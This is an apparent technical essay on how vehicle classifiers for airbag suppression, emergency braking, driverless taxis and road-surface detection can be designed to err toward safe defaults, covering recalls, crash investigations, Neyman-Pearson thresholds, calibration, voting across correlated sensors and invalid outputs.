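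Safe Ride News' *Nissan/Infiniti Issues Two Recalls Affecting Children* reports that a second recall covered 620,000 Sentras for the opposite error, in which the airbag might stay on when it should switch off. If the developers had simply moved a threshold to stop the system from mistaking adults for children, it would have mistaken more children for adults.

The recall notices attribute the errors to software and sensors and do not mention machine learning. Seat systems of that period typically compared a weight or pressure signal with limits engineers had set. The recalls therefore provide evidence about the function but little about learned models, though the same table would apply to a learned classifier.

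In the FMVSS 208 suppression tests, the system must turn the airbag off for dummies that represent children of up to six years (about 23 kg) and leave it on for a dummy that represents a small woman (about 49 kg). Many older children and teenagers weigh between these two amounts, and the manufacturer chooses where the boundary lies. According to a Mercedes-Benz manual, the system may turn the airbag off or leave it on for a teenager or small adult.

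The rule partly compensates for this by requiring a status lamp that tells the occupants when the system has suppressed the airbag for someone it classifies as a child. According to the Mercedes-Benz manual, an adult must move to a rear seat if the lamp stays lit. This works better than most warnings because the passenger knows she is an adult and can usually move before the car sets off. But she has to notice the lamp and know what it means. The lamp also helps less if the classification changes during the drive. NHTSA wrote in another letter that a system which regularly turned the airbag on and off would be "problematic".

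### Braking for an obstacle, or for nothing

Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, a radar or both to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver does not. Carmakers now fit it to nearly all new US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The car may hit an obstacle if the system misses it, but may be hit from behind if the system brakes when there is no obstacle.

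One can still reasonably argue that "do not brake" is a safe default, because the driver remains responsible for braking and a car whose system stays inactive is no less safe than a car without one. This argument is weaker if drivers have come to rely on the system, and at night, when they may not see a pedestrian themselves. It also conflicts with FMVSS No. 127, the US performance rule for emergency braking, which treats a missed obstacle in its tests as a system failure.

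According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the rule requires cars to avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The rule also has two tests for false activation, one in which the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks and one in which it passes between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of deceleration in either test.

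The two aims conflict at high speed because a faster car must start braking earlier, while the time a driver needs to swerve does not depend on speed. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car with speed *v* and deceleration *a* must start braking at least *v*/(2*a*) seconds before it would otherwise reach the obstacle. A driver who swerves needs √(2*y*/*a*ₛ) seconds, where *y* is the sideways distance and *a*ₛ the sideways acceleration. With *y* = 2 metres and *a*ₛ = 5 m/s², this is about 0.9 seconds.

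| Speed | Latest moment to brake (friction coefficient 0.9) | Latest moment to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0.6 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |
| 100 km/h | 1.6 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |

At 40 km/h, the system can wait until the driver can no longer swerve, so it rarely needs to brake for a driver who is about to steer around the obstacle. At 100 km/h, it has to brake about 0.7 seconds before that point, when some drivers would still have avoided the obstacle themselves. If it braked only once the driver could no longer swerve, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 66 km/h. A better classifier would not remove this conflict, because part of the uncertainty is about what the driver will do.

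Hyundai's recall of May 2026 involved an error on the side of caution. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), the company explains that the camera software was "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes and could brake earlier than drivers expected. This tuning made hazardous errors more frequent. Hyundai had received 376 reports, four of which described rear-end crashes with a total of four alleged injuries. The recall covers 421,078 vehicles, and the remedy was to retune the activation timing and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

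The 376 reports amount to about one per 1,100 vehicles, although many drivers never report such an event. Two track scenarios are unlikely to reveal a problem this rare. Hyundai also took about five months to reproduce the behaviour after it began investigating in January 2025.

NHTSA had counted 1,294 similar complaints about needless braking in Honda CR-V and Accord models when it upgraded its investigation in April 2024. After removing duplicates and adding other sources, the agency had 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to the defect. Some dealers had told owners that the behaviour was normal for the system, as one would expect with a functional insufficiency, where no part is broken. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a second investigation, into an estimated 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a July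 bulletin, offers new software for many of the CR-Vs and Accords because "unexpected vehicle deceleration may occur". NHTSA also investigated Tesla for over four years and closed that case in June 2026. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 owner reports.

These counts do not show that emergency braking does more harm than good, because drivers have a reason to complain about a needless stop but rarely report a crash the system prevented. Harris and colleagues cite NHTSA's estimate that FMVSS 127 would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

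On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the rule's deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, notes that 2025 models had difficulty at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency also asks for data on false activations. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Extra time could help developers reduce both missed braking and false activations, but a system that was only made to brake more readily could pass the collision tests and cause more rear-end crashes.

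### Tempe, 2018: an object that kept changing class

The argument for leaving the decision to the driver is even weaker in an automated vehicle, and it doesn't apply if there is no driver. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a human operator struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 70 km/h. On a dry road, full braking would have stopped the car in little more than 20 metres.

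The software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as "other", switched between the two several times, and later classified her as a bicycle. It predicted movement based on the class, assuming that a vehicle would continue along its lane and that an "other" object was stationary. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

As the pedestrian walked steadily towards the car's path, the software repeatedly changed her class, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. This mattered because software needs several past positions to estimate a pedestrian's movement, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.5 seconds.

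At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent but withheld braking for a second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the design allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise the car would sound an alert and slow down gently. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. By a rough calculation that ignores the time the brakes need to build up force, braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 km/h.

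The uncertainty about her class did not have to be dangerous. The car should slow down whether a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian is about to enter its lane, so one response was tolerable for every plausible class. The software could have kept her position history when the label changed and braked for anything on a collision course. It could also have treated "other" as a warning that it did not recognise the object. Instead, the prediction software responded to that label with an assumption that is hazardous for anything that moves.

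Uber later removed the suppression period and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a collision. This change means more needless braking but fewer or less severe collisions, a trade-off that is easier to justify if the car rarely raises a false alarm.

### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, but it hit her too and stopped. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

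The engineering firm Exponent investigated the software for a report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for Cruise (2024). Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the vehicle pulled over instead of remaining stationary. A side camera recorded the woman's legs, but the software did not classify or track them as part of a person.

| Response after the first stop | Minor contact, nobody near the car | Person under or against the car |
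|---|---|---|
| Pull over | tolerable | **hazardous**: drags the person |
| Stay where it is | usually tolerable on a slow city street | tolerable |

Staying put is close to a safe default on a slow street, where the main consequence is a blocked lane. On a motorway at night it would be unsafe, because other vehicles could hit the stationary taxi at high speed. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software to keep the car stationary in more kinds of collision. This change suits the street where the crash happened. After a collision, the original software moved the car unless it had positive evidence that the collision was serious, but it should first have required positive evidence that nobody was in the way.

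### San Francisco, 2025: too many cars asking for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes asked first for confirmation that this was the safest choice. The company says the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a backlog of requests delayed some of the answers.

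Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing one car might therefore require moving another first.

It is tolerable for one taxi to wait a few seconds at a junction for an answer. The trouble came from many taxis waiting at once, which a table covering a single vehicle does not show. In a hypothetical fleet, remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one takes five minutes to reach the front of the queue. A developer who sized the team for independent requests would miss this,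 because the power cut causes the same uncertainty in every taxi.

A power outage can also cut a robotaxi's connection to the people who are supposed to help it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that cellular networks failed as well, and warns of the consequences if hundreds of robotaxis stopped during an earthquake or a fire. Waymo paused its service in the area and directed its taxis to pull over and park. It has since begun to send them information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This change leaves fewer possible explanations for a dark signal, but it also reduces the number of human checks, so any mistakes at dark junctions are less likely to be caught.

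### Changing the response

When neither response is tolerable in every situation, designers can add a third. This helps only if the new response is tolerable in all of them, at least until better evidence arrives. Uber's one-second delay failed this test when a person really was in the way. Waymo's request for confirmation was tolerable for a single taxi but not for a large number of them.

A graded response matches the strength of the action to the strength of the evidence. An emergency braking system can warn first, then brake gently, and brake hard only once it is more certain. Suppose that a car at 100 km/h needs one second to confirm an obstacle. With a friction coefficient of 0.9, the options compare as follows:

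| During the second of doubt | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|
| Brake fully at once | 44 m |
| Brake gently at 3 m/s² | 61 m |
| Do nothing | 71 m |

Gentle braking recovers 10 of the 27 metres that the car would otherwise lose by waiting. If the alarm is false, the car has slowed by only 11 km/h, which gives the driver behind a much better chance of reacting. Gentle braking is still not enough if the obstacle is 50 metres away. Honda appears to have adjusted both the wait and the braking in its 2026 campaign, since the new software changes when its assistance systems slow the car and by how much.

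Airbags can also inflate with different levels of force. Instead of suppression, FMVSS 208 allows a bag that inflates gently enough to keep the forces on a child dummy below set injury limits. However, a large adult in a severe crash needs a stiffer bag than a child can safely withstand, so "airbag on" is not a safe default at any single inflation level.

### More sensing

Additional sensors leave the responses as they are, but can make doubtful cases less common. How much they help depends on how the software combines them. Suppose that each sensor misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of the cases where nothing is there, and that their errors are independent:

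| Rule for braking | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors detects an obstacle | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two sensors detect an obstacle | 2% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors detect an obstacle | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, the designers can reduce one kind of error, but the other increases. That would be fine for tyre noise, where only a wrong "dry" is hazardous. Emergency braking needs something closer to the last rule, which reduces both. However, the figures are valid only if the sensors' errors are independent, and heavy rain or darkness can affect several sensors at once. The Cruise crash also shows that a sensor is of little use if the software does not act on its data. A run-time monitor involves the same trade-off. The one in SMIRK, a simulated pedestrian-braking system, can reject detections, which prevents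 needless braking but could also cause the system to ignore a real pedestrian.

### Handing over to the driver

Handover works well if a person has better information and enough time, as is often the case when the airbag lamp comes on. When an obstacle appears suddenly, the driver usually has neither, with a second or two at most to react and perhaps without watching the road. In Tempe, Uber's operator had been looking at her phone, and she began to steer only an instant before the impact.

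UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, generally gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to bring itself to a stop. A car at 100 km/h covers 278 metres in that time. The automated system has to control the car during those seconds, and afterwards if nobody responds. Handover can therefore suit a gradual problem, such as worsening weather, but designers still need an acceptable response for the time before the driver takes over.

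### Choosing a safe state for the situation

If no single response is tolerable in every situation, designers can specify a different one for each. A taxi might stay where it is after a collision on a city street, but head for the hard shoulder if its camera becomes dirty on a motorway. SAE International's J3016 (2021) defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. The manoeuvre used to reach that condition, such as a lane change followed by a stop, also carries risks. A standby driver may perform this fallback, but a driverless vehicle must perform it itself.

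The car has to identify the situation correctly to choose the right safe state. Cruise's car relied on a collision classifier to decide whether to stop or pull over, so an error in that classifier made it choose the wrong fallback. Engineers therefore need to apply the safe-default test again to whatever selects the safe state. It helps if the selection relies on something simpler and more reliable than the output in doubt, such as a map that distinguishes motorways from city streets. The car should also be able to carry out the fallback without the sensor or network connection whose failure triggered it.

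UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved common safety requirements and a shared validation method for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a framework that requires a safety management system and a safety case, in which the manufacturer has to show that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Under such an approach, a manufacturer whose fallback is to stop the car also has to show that stopping is acceptable in the places where the car will do it.

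One of the two parallel texts is UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Amendments to the fallback requirements were among the last changes before the vote. The regulation falls under a 1958 agreement that gives countries six months after formal notification to object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The other text is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States. It binds manufacturers only once a country has written it into national law.

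## Making the classifier err toward the safe answer

When a function has a safe default, designers can bias the classifier toward it. For a chassis control that classifies the road surface from tyre noise, this means fewer wrong "dry" outputs but more wrong "not dry" ones. The designers have to decide how many conservative errors they will accept to avoid one hazardous error, and then make the classifier meet that trade-off on real roads.

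### A threshold from costs

Suppose that a classifier estimates the probability *p* that the road is dry. Let *c*ₕ be the cost of a hazardous error and *c*_c the cost of a conservative one, and let correct answers cost nothing. "Dry" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ. The expected cost of "not dry" is *p* × *c*_c. "Dry" is therefore the cheaper answer when

(1 − *p*)*c*ₕ < *p* × *c*_c, which is the same as *p* > *c*ₕ / (*c*ₕ + *c*_c).

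*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for two-class problems in general. The threshold is 0.5 if both errors cost the same, and 0.99 if a hazardous error costs 99 times as much as a conservative one. At *p* = 0.97 the road is very probably dry, but reporting "dry" has an expected cost of 2.97 units and reporting "not dry" only 0.97, so the classifier should report "not dry".

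Only the ratio of the costs matters, but engineers can easily get it wrong by measuring the two costs from different baselines. Elkan found this mistake in a data set on German bank loans, which assigns a cost to turning away a good customer but not to turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. For the chassis control, a sensible baseline is a car that always uses its cautious settings. The cost of a conservative error is then the benefit the driver would have had from the dry-road settings.

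That benefit is small, while the loss from a hazardous error includes the chance of a serious crash. Engineers could defend treating the loss as a thousand or a million times the benefit, which gives thresholds of 0.999 and 0.999999. Few classifiers estimate probabilities that precisely. The rule also minimises the average loss without limiting the hazardous error rate, whereas safety requirements usually set a limit.

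### A cap on the hazardous error rate

In Neyman-Pearson classification, engineers set a maximum hazardous error rate α, then look for the classifier with the lowest conservative error rate among those that stay within that limit. They don't have to assign weights to the two kinds of error, but they do have to justify α, for instance by deriving it from a vehicle-level target, as Hawkins did for stop signs.

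Setting the threshold so that the classifier labels 5% of a sample of non-dry road recordings "dry" does not reliably meet a 5% cap, even with recordings not used in training. The sample is sometimes easier to classify than non-dry roads in general, and the threshold is then too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%.

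Their own procedure leaves a margin for this:

1. Train the classifier on the dry recordings and half of the non-dry ones.
2. Apply it to the remaining *n* non-dry recordings and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, and report "dry" only for scores above it.
4. Choose the smallest *k* for which the probability of violating the cap is at most δ, a tolerance such as 5%.

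The probability in the last step is at most

Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − α)^*j* α^(*n*−*j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* recordings out of *n*. To see why, let *q* be the score that a share α of all non-dry roads exceed. The classifier violates the cap only if its threshold is below *q*, and this requires at least *k* of the *n* scores to be below *q*. Each score is below *q* with probability 1 − α, which gives the binomial sum.

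With 100 held-out recordings and a cap of 5%, the formula gives:

| Held-out non-dry recordings that score above the threshold | Chance that the true hazardous error rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 11.8% |
| 5 | 61.6% |

To be 95% confident of a 5% cap, the engineers can allow only one error in the 100 recordings, not five. With fewer than 59 recordings, even setting the threshold at the highest score would not give them that confidence.

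This guarantee holds for any classifier, however poor, because the procedure uses only the order of the scores. A poor classifier will label most dry roads "not dry". But the procedure assumes that the recordings are independent and come from the same conditions as later driving, an assumption Tong and colleagues list as a limitation. A hundred short recordings from one drive on one wet motorway provide little more evidence than a single recording, so the held-out data should come from many drives, tyres and surfaces.

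Developers can also build the cap into the training, but they still need a margin. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, found that classifiers trained this way miss the required level on average. Huang's explanation is that classifiers tend to perform better on their training data than on new data.

For a given set of scores, the cost rule and the cap both just select a threshold. One of the simulations by Tong and colleagues shows what each choice costs. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for one class and on 2 for the other. If we call these classes "not dry" and "dry", and assume that they are equally common, the error rates are:

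| How the engineers set the threshold | Threshold | Hazardous error rate | Conservative error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| Cap of 5% | 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
| Cap of 1% | 2.33 | 1% | 63% |
| Costs of 99 to 1 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90% |

No threshold makes both rates small, because the two bell curves overlap too much. To improve both, the developers would need better features, a better sensor or a better classifier.

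### Weighted training losses

Developers can also bias the classifier during training. Training minimises a loss, the sum of penalties for poor scores on the training examples, and developers can give the non-dry examples more weight in that sum. Elkan calculated the weight that should have the same effect as a different threshold. To make a classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 behave as if the threshold were 0.99, developers would multiply the weight of every non-dry example by 0.99/0.01 = 99.

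He nevertheless advised against rebalancing the examples, because it had little effect on the decision trees and Bayesian classifiers he analysed. He recommended training on the data as they are and applying the threshold afterwards.

Weights are even less dependable in deep networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights changed the networks' answers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of the test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed on 78%.

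The likely reason is that a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no training errors for the weights to influence. A small model has to get some examples wrong, and the weights determine which.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, restored part of the effect, but the size of the bias then depended on the penalty's strength, which developers normally choose for other reasons. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) confirmed that the effect of the weights fades, but found that L2 regularisation did not restore it when one class was much rarer than the other. A developer who weights wet roads 99 times as heavily therefore cannot assume that the network has become cautious. The developer can check this by measuring the network's error rates on held-out recordings, and a threshold chosen from those recordings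 works with or without weights.

### Shifted prototypes

If a classifier compares sounds with a "dry" prototype, developers can also bias it by reducing the distance within which a sound counts as dry or by shifting the measured features toward the "not dry" prototype. Burton and colleagues mention the second option for their tyre-noise classifier.

These are not equally safe. In the earlier invented example, the "dry" prototype is at (4, 3), the "not dry" prototype is at (8, 7), and the classifier reports "dry" within a distance of 1.5 from the "dry" prototype. Suppose an unfamiliar slippery surface produces the features (2.8, 2.0), on the side of the "dry" prototype facing away from the "not dry" prototype. Its distance is 1.56, so the classifier correctly reports "not dry". If the developers raise both features of every sound by 0.2, which moves them toward the "not dry" prototype, the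 distance falls to 1.28 and the output changes to "dry".

The shift moves the "dry" region away from the known slippery roads, but it also adds sounds on the far side that the region used to exclude. Reducing the distance from 1.5 to 1.3 only removes sounds from the region, so it is the better choice unless the developers are confident that no slippery road makes the sounds that the shift would add.

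### Voting over sensors and time

Suppose a classifier evaluates five short stretches of sound, called windows, and reports "dry" only if it labels all five dry. On a wet road, it mislabels each window as dry with a probability of 2%. If the errors are independent, the probability of wrongly reporting "dry" is 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion. If the errors always occur together, so that either all five windows are mislabeled or none are, the probability is still 2%.

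The vote also makes "dry" harder to obtain on a dry road. If the classifier recognises each dry window 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five agree only 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. A slightly weaker rule avoids most of this loss:

| Rule for reporting "dry" | Hazardous error rate, independent errors | Hazardous error rate, identical errors | Dry roads recognised, independent errors |
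|---|---|---|---|
| One window | 2% | 2% | 95% |
| At least four of five windows | 0.8 in a million | 2% | 98% |
| All five windows | 3.2 in a billion | 2% | 77% |

Consecutive windows come from the same microphone, tyre and road, so their errors are probably highly correlated. Voting over time can filter out an error caused by a stone hitting the wheel housing, but it does little when a wet surface sounds dry for two kilometres.

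Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving …?*, studied how much even weak dependence between classifiers' errors matters. If two classifiers each have an error rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability ρ*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*². For pairs of image-recognition networks, they measured a ρ of about 0.7 when the networks were trained on the same images and about 0.6 when they were trained on separate images. Changing the network's architecture or starting values made almost no difference. In a separate experiment, networks that saw the same handwritten digit from different angles had an average correlation of about 0.25.

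With an error rate of 2% for each classifier, these correlations would give:

| Correlation of the errors | Both classifiers wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 0.06% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 (identical) | 2% |

With an error correlation of 0.6, the second network removes only about 40% of the hazardous errors, while an independent one would remove 98%. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to make different errors. A mild penalty on shared errors helped the pair slightly, but a strong one reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. These were small networks classifying simple images, so the exact correlations may not apply to tyre noise, but developers have no reason to assume that the correlations in their own systems are near zero.

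Using different sensors is more promising than using different networks. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes a majority vote among three sensing systems based on different technologies. If each system has an error rate of at most *p*, the majority is wrong with probability at most 3*cp*², where *c* is how many times more often two systems may fail together than independent systems would. For *p* = 2% and *c* = 1, the bound is 0.12%. If two systems always failed together, *c* would be 50 and the bound would be 6%, which is not useful because it is higher than the error rate of a single system.

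*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured the effect of adding detectors in simulated driving. Going from one detection model to five raised the average share of cases that at least one model got right from 81% to 96%, but lowered the share that all of them got right from 81% to 63%. Models from the same family tended to make the same errors. Five cameras feeding one model gave a similar pattern, with shares of 90% and 69%.

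Separate development teams do not guarantee independent failures either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports strongly correlated failures among 24 versions of a program, and points out that an ambiguous specification can mislead every team in the same way. A road-surface specification might, for example, leave unclear whether a road with a barely visible film of water counts as dry. If the people labeling the recordings label it dry, every classifier trained on those labels will also classify it as dry.

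### If the scores are not real probabilities

The cost rule needs calibrated scores. In a calibrated classifier, about 99% of the inputs given a 99% probability of being dry are in fact dry. If only 95% are, and the costs are 99 to 1, "dry" has an expected cost of 4.95 and "not dry" 0.95, so the rule selects the answer with about five times the expected cost.

Such overconfidence is common. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that accurate modern classifiers can be poorly calibrated, as *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) recounts. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant fitted on held-out data. This makes the cost rule usable, but it does not make the classifier better at telling dry roads from wet ones. *Cost-Sensitive Support Vector Machines* (2012) explains that rescaling the scores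 does not change which combinations of the two error rates the classifier can achieve.

A cap set by the procedure of Tong and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it does not treat scores as probabilities. Engineers with enough held-out recordings should therefore prefer it. If they still need probabilities, they have to check calibration under the conditions the car will drive in. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that calibration gets worse on changed data even when accuracy partly holds up.

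### Confident errors

A higher threshold corrects only the errors whose scores lie below it. For example, if a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 labels 30 of 1,000 wet recordings "dry", and 20 of those score between 0.5 and 0.99, raising the threshold to 0.99 removes those 20 errors. The other 10 score above 0.99. They may have the same scores as ordinary dry roads, in which case a threshold high enough to remove them would also remove most of the correct "dry" outputs.

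Voting is weakest against errors made with high confidence. In the study by Gottschalk and colleagues, the correlation between the two networks' errors was close to 1 when both were at their most confident, so they shared nearly every error.

This limits what biasing can achieve, but biasing is still worthwhile because the 20 borderline errors are dangerous too. A cap based on held-out recordings also covers the confident errors, if the recordings contain them. If meeting the cap requires a threshold so high that the classifier almost never outputs "dry", the developers at least learn that the sensor or the features are inadequate. No choice of threshold will reveal confident errors on surfaces missing from the recordings.

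### Other regions and seasons

A score also reflects how common dry roads were in the training data. Suppose that 90% of the training recordings came from dry roads, but the car now drives through an autumn in which only 60% of roads are dry. Elkan derived the correction. If *b* is the old share of dry roads and *b*′ the new one, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) have to be multiplied by

[*b*′/(1 − *b*′)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)].

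In this example the factor is 1.5/9, or one sixth. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying by the factor reduces them to 16.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. To keep a threshold of 0.99 on the corrected probability, the engineers would have to raise the threshold on the uncorrected score to about 0.998.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes how to estimate the new class frequencies after deployment, so that software can correct the classifier's scores. For a safety function, it would be prudent to let such an estimate raise the threshold but never lower it. Otherwise, a long dry summer would make the classifier more likely to report "dry" when the rain returns.

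A cap on the hazardous error rate does not depend on how common non-dry roads are, because the rate is calculated only over those roads. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) proves this for its own version of the method, which caps both error rates. The number of hazardous errors still grows with the time a car spends on non-dry roads. At a rate of 2%, a car that spends 10% of its time on them makes a hazardous error in 0.2% of all windows, and a car that spends 40% does so in 0.8%.

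All these results assume that wet roads sound as they did in the recordings and have only become more or less frequent. Winter breaks this assumption, because "not dry" then means snow and slush more often than water. Suppose the hazardous error rate is 1% on water and 10% on snow. If the held-out recordings are 90% water and 10% snow, the overall rate is 1.9%, which meets a cap of 2%. In a region where the proportions are reversed, the same classifier has a rate of 9.1%.

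Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, study this harder case, in which both classes may change. They show that a classifier can meet the cap on the original data but exceed it on the new data. Their procedure combines the old data with some labelled examples from the new conditions. If the old data are uninformative, the procedure does about as well as it would with the new examples alone. The developers therefore still have to record non-dry roads in the new region, and with few such recordings the error rate can exceed the cap by a wide margin.

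If developers can list the surfaces in advance, a simpler precaution is to apply the cap separately to water, snow, mud and leaves, and use the highest of the resulting thresholds. The hazardous error rate then stays below the cap whatever the mix of these surfaces, as long as each sounds as it did in the recordings. This requires a larger set of recordings and causes more conservative errors on dry roads.

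### The cost in availability

Every method so far makes the classifier output "dry" less often on dry roads. This reduces the function's availability, which is the share of dry driving in which the car can use its dry-road settings. With the bell curves from the simulation and a cap of 1%, availability would be 37%. A driver might then see the settings change for no apparent reason and switch the function off, if the car allows it. A manufacturer might decide that the function is not worth its cost.

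The engineers may also weaken the protection to get the benefit back, much as Uber delayed emergency braking in the Tempe car because of false alarms. The pressure to do this affects safety even though each conservative error is harmless by itself.

A cautious threshold can work, but the tolerable number of conservative errors differs widely between functions. Drivers may barely notice slightly cautious suspension settings, but they certainly notice needless braking. Before choosing the threshold, engineers can set a minimum availability alongside the cap on hazardous errors. They will then find out during development whether the classifier can meet both, and won't have to relax the threshold after the first complaints.

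Sometimes a classifier cannot keep both error rates acceptably low, as Rava and Gang show with data on whether criminal defendants reoffend. A standard Neyman-Pearson classifier kept the capped error rate below its 25% limit in most trials, but the other error rate was far above 25%. When the classes overlap this much, no classifier that must always choose a class can meet both limits, even if the exact distribution of each class is known. Developers of a road-surface classifier with this problem would need a better sensor or would have to let the classifier withhold its answer in doubtful cases.

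## When the classifier should give no answer

A road-surface classifier with only two outputs has to report "dry" or "not dry" even when mud covers the microphone. An invalid output lets it signal explicitly that it has no usable answer for the input.

An invalid output is easy to confuse with a negative result, a low confidence value or a missing message. "Not dry" describes the road, whereas after an invalid output the road may be in any condition, including dry. A low confidence value still accompanies a class, and a receiving function that ignores the value will act on the class. If no message arrives, the classifier may have crashed or the vehicle network may have lost the message, and the receiving function detects the problem only after a timeout. An invalid output arrives on time and shows that the classifier is still running.

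Hariharan and colleagues' classifier cannot withhold an answer. Its training data included no wet roads, partly because tyres behave similarly on dry and wet roads as long as they slip very little. The classifier would therefore probably output "grip" on a wet road.

### What it adds to "not dry"

For the tyre-noise classifier of Burton and colleagues, an invalid output adds no safety because the chassis control uses cautious settings with or without it, but there can still be good reasons to have one.

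Several functions may receive the same output. Chassis control can treat "not dry" and "invalid" alike, but emergency braking, if it also uses the output, must distinguish them. A "not dry" caused by mud on the microphone could trigger the premature stop described earlier, while "invalid" would let the braking system keep its usual assumption about friction.

Separating invalid outputs from "not dry" outputs also helps a workshop diagnose faults. A month of "not dry" outputs may result from a broken microphone or wet weather, while a month of invalid outputs points much more clearly to a defect. The separation also helps the manufacturer decide where to record new training data. If the share of invalid outputs on one stretch of motorway jumps from 2% to 15% after resurfacing, the manufacturer knows to record there, whereas the same jump in "not dry" outputs would look like rain. Neither signal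 would reveal a surface that the classifier misclassifies as dry asphalt with high confidence.

The case for an invalid output is strongest when the function has no safe default. If a seat classifier cannot tell a child from a small adult, an invalid output could trigger a message asking the passenger to move to the back seat. But if the car crashes before the passenger moves, the airbag still has to be either on or off. An invalid output therefore helps such a function only to the extent that the vehicle has a tolerable response to it.

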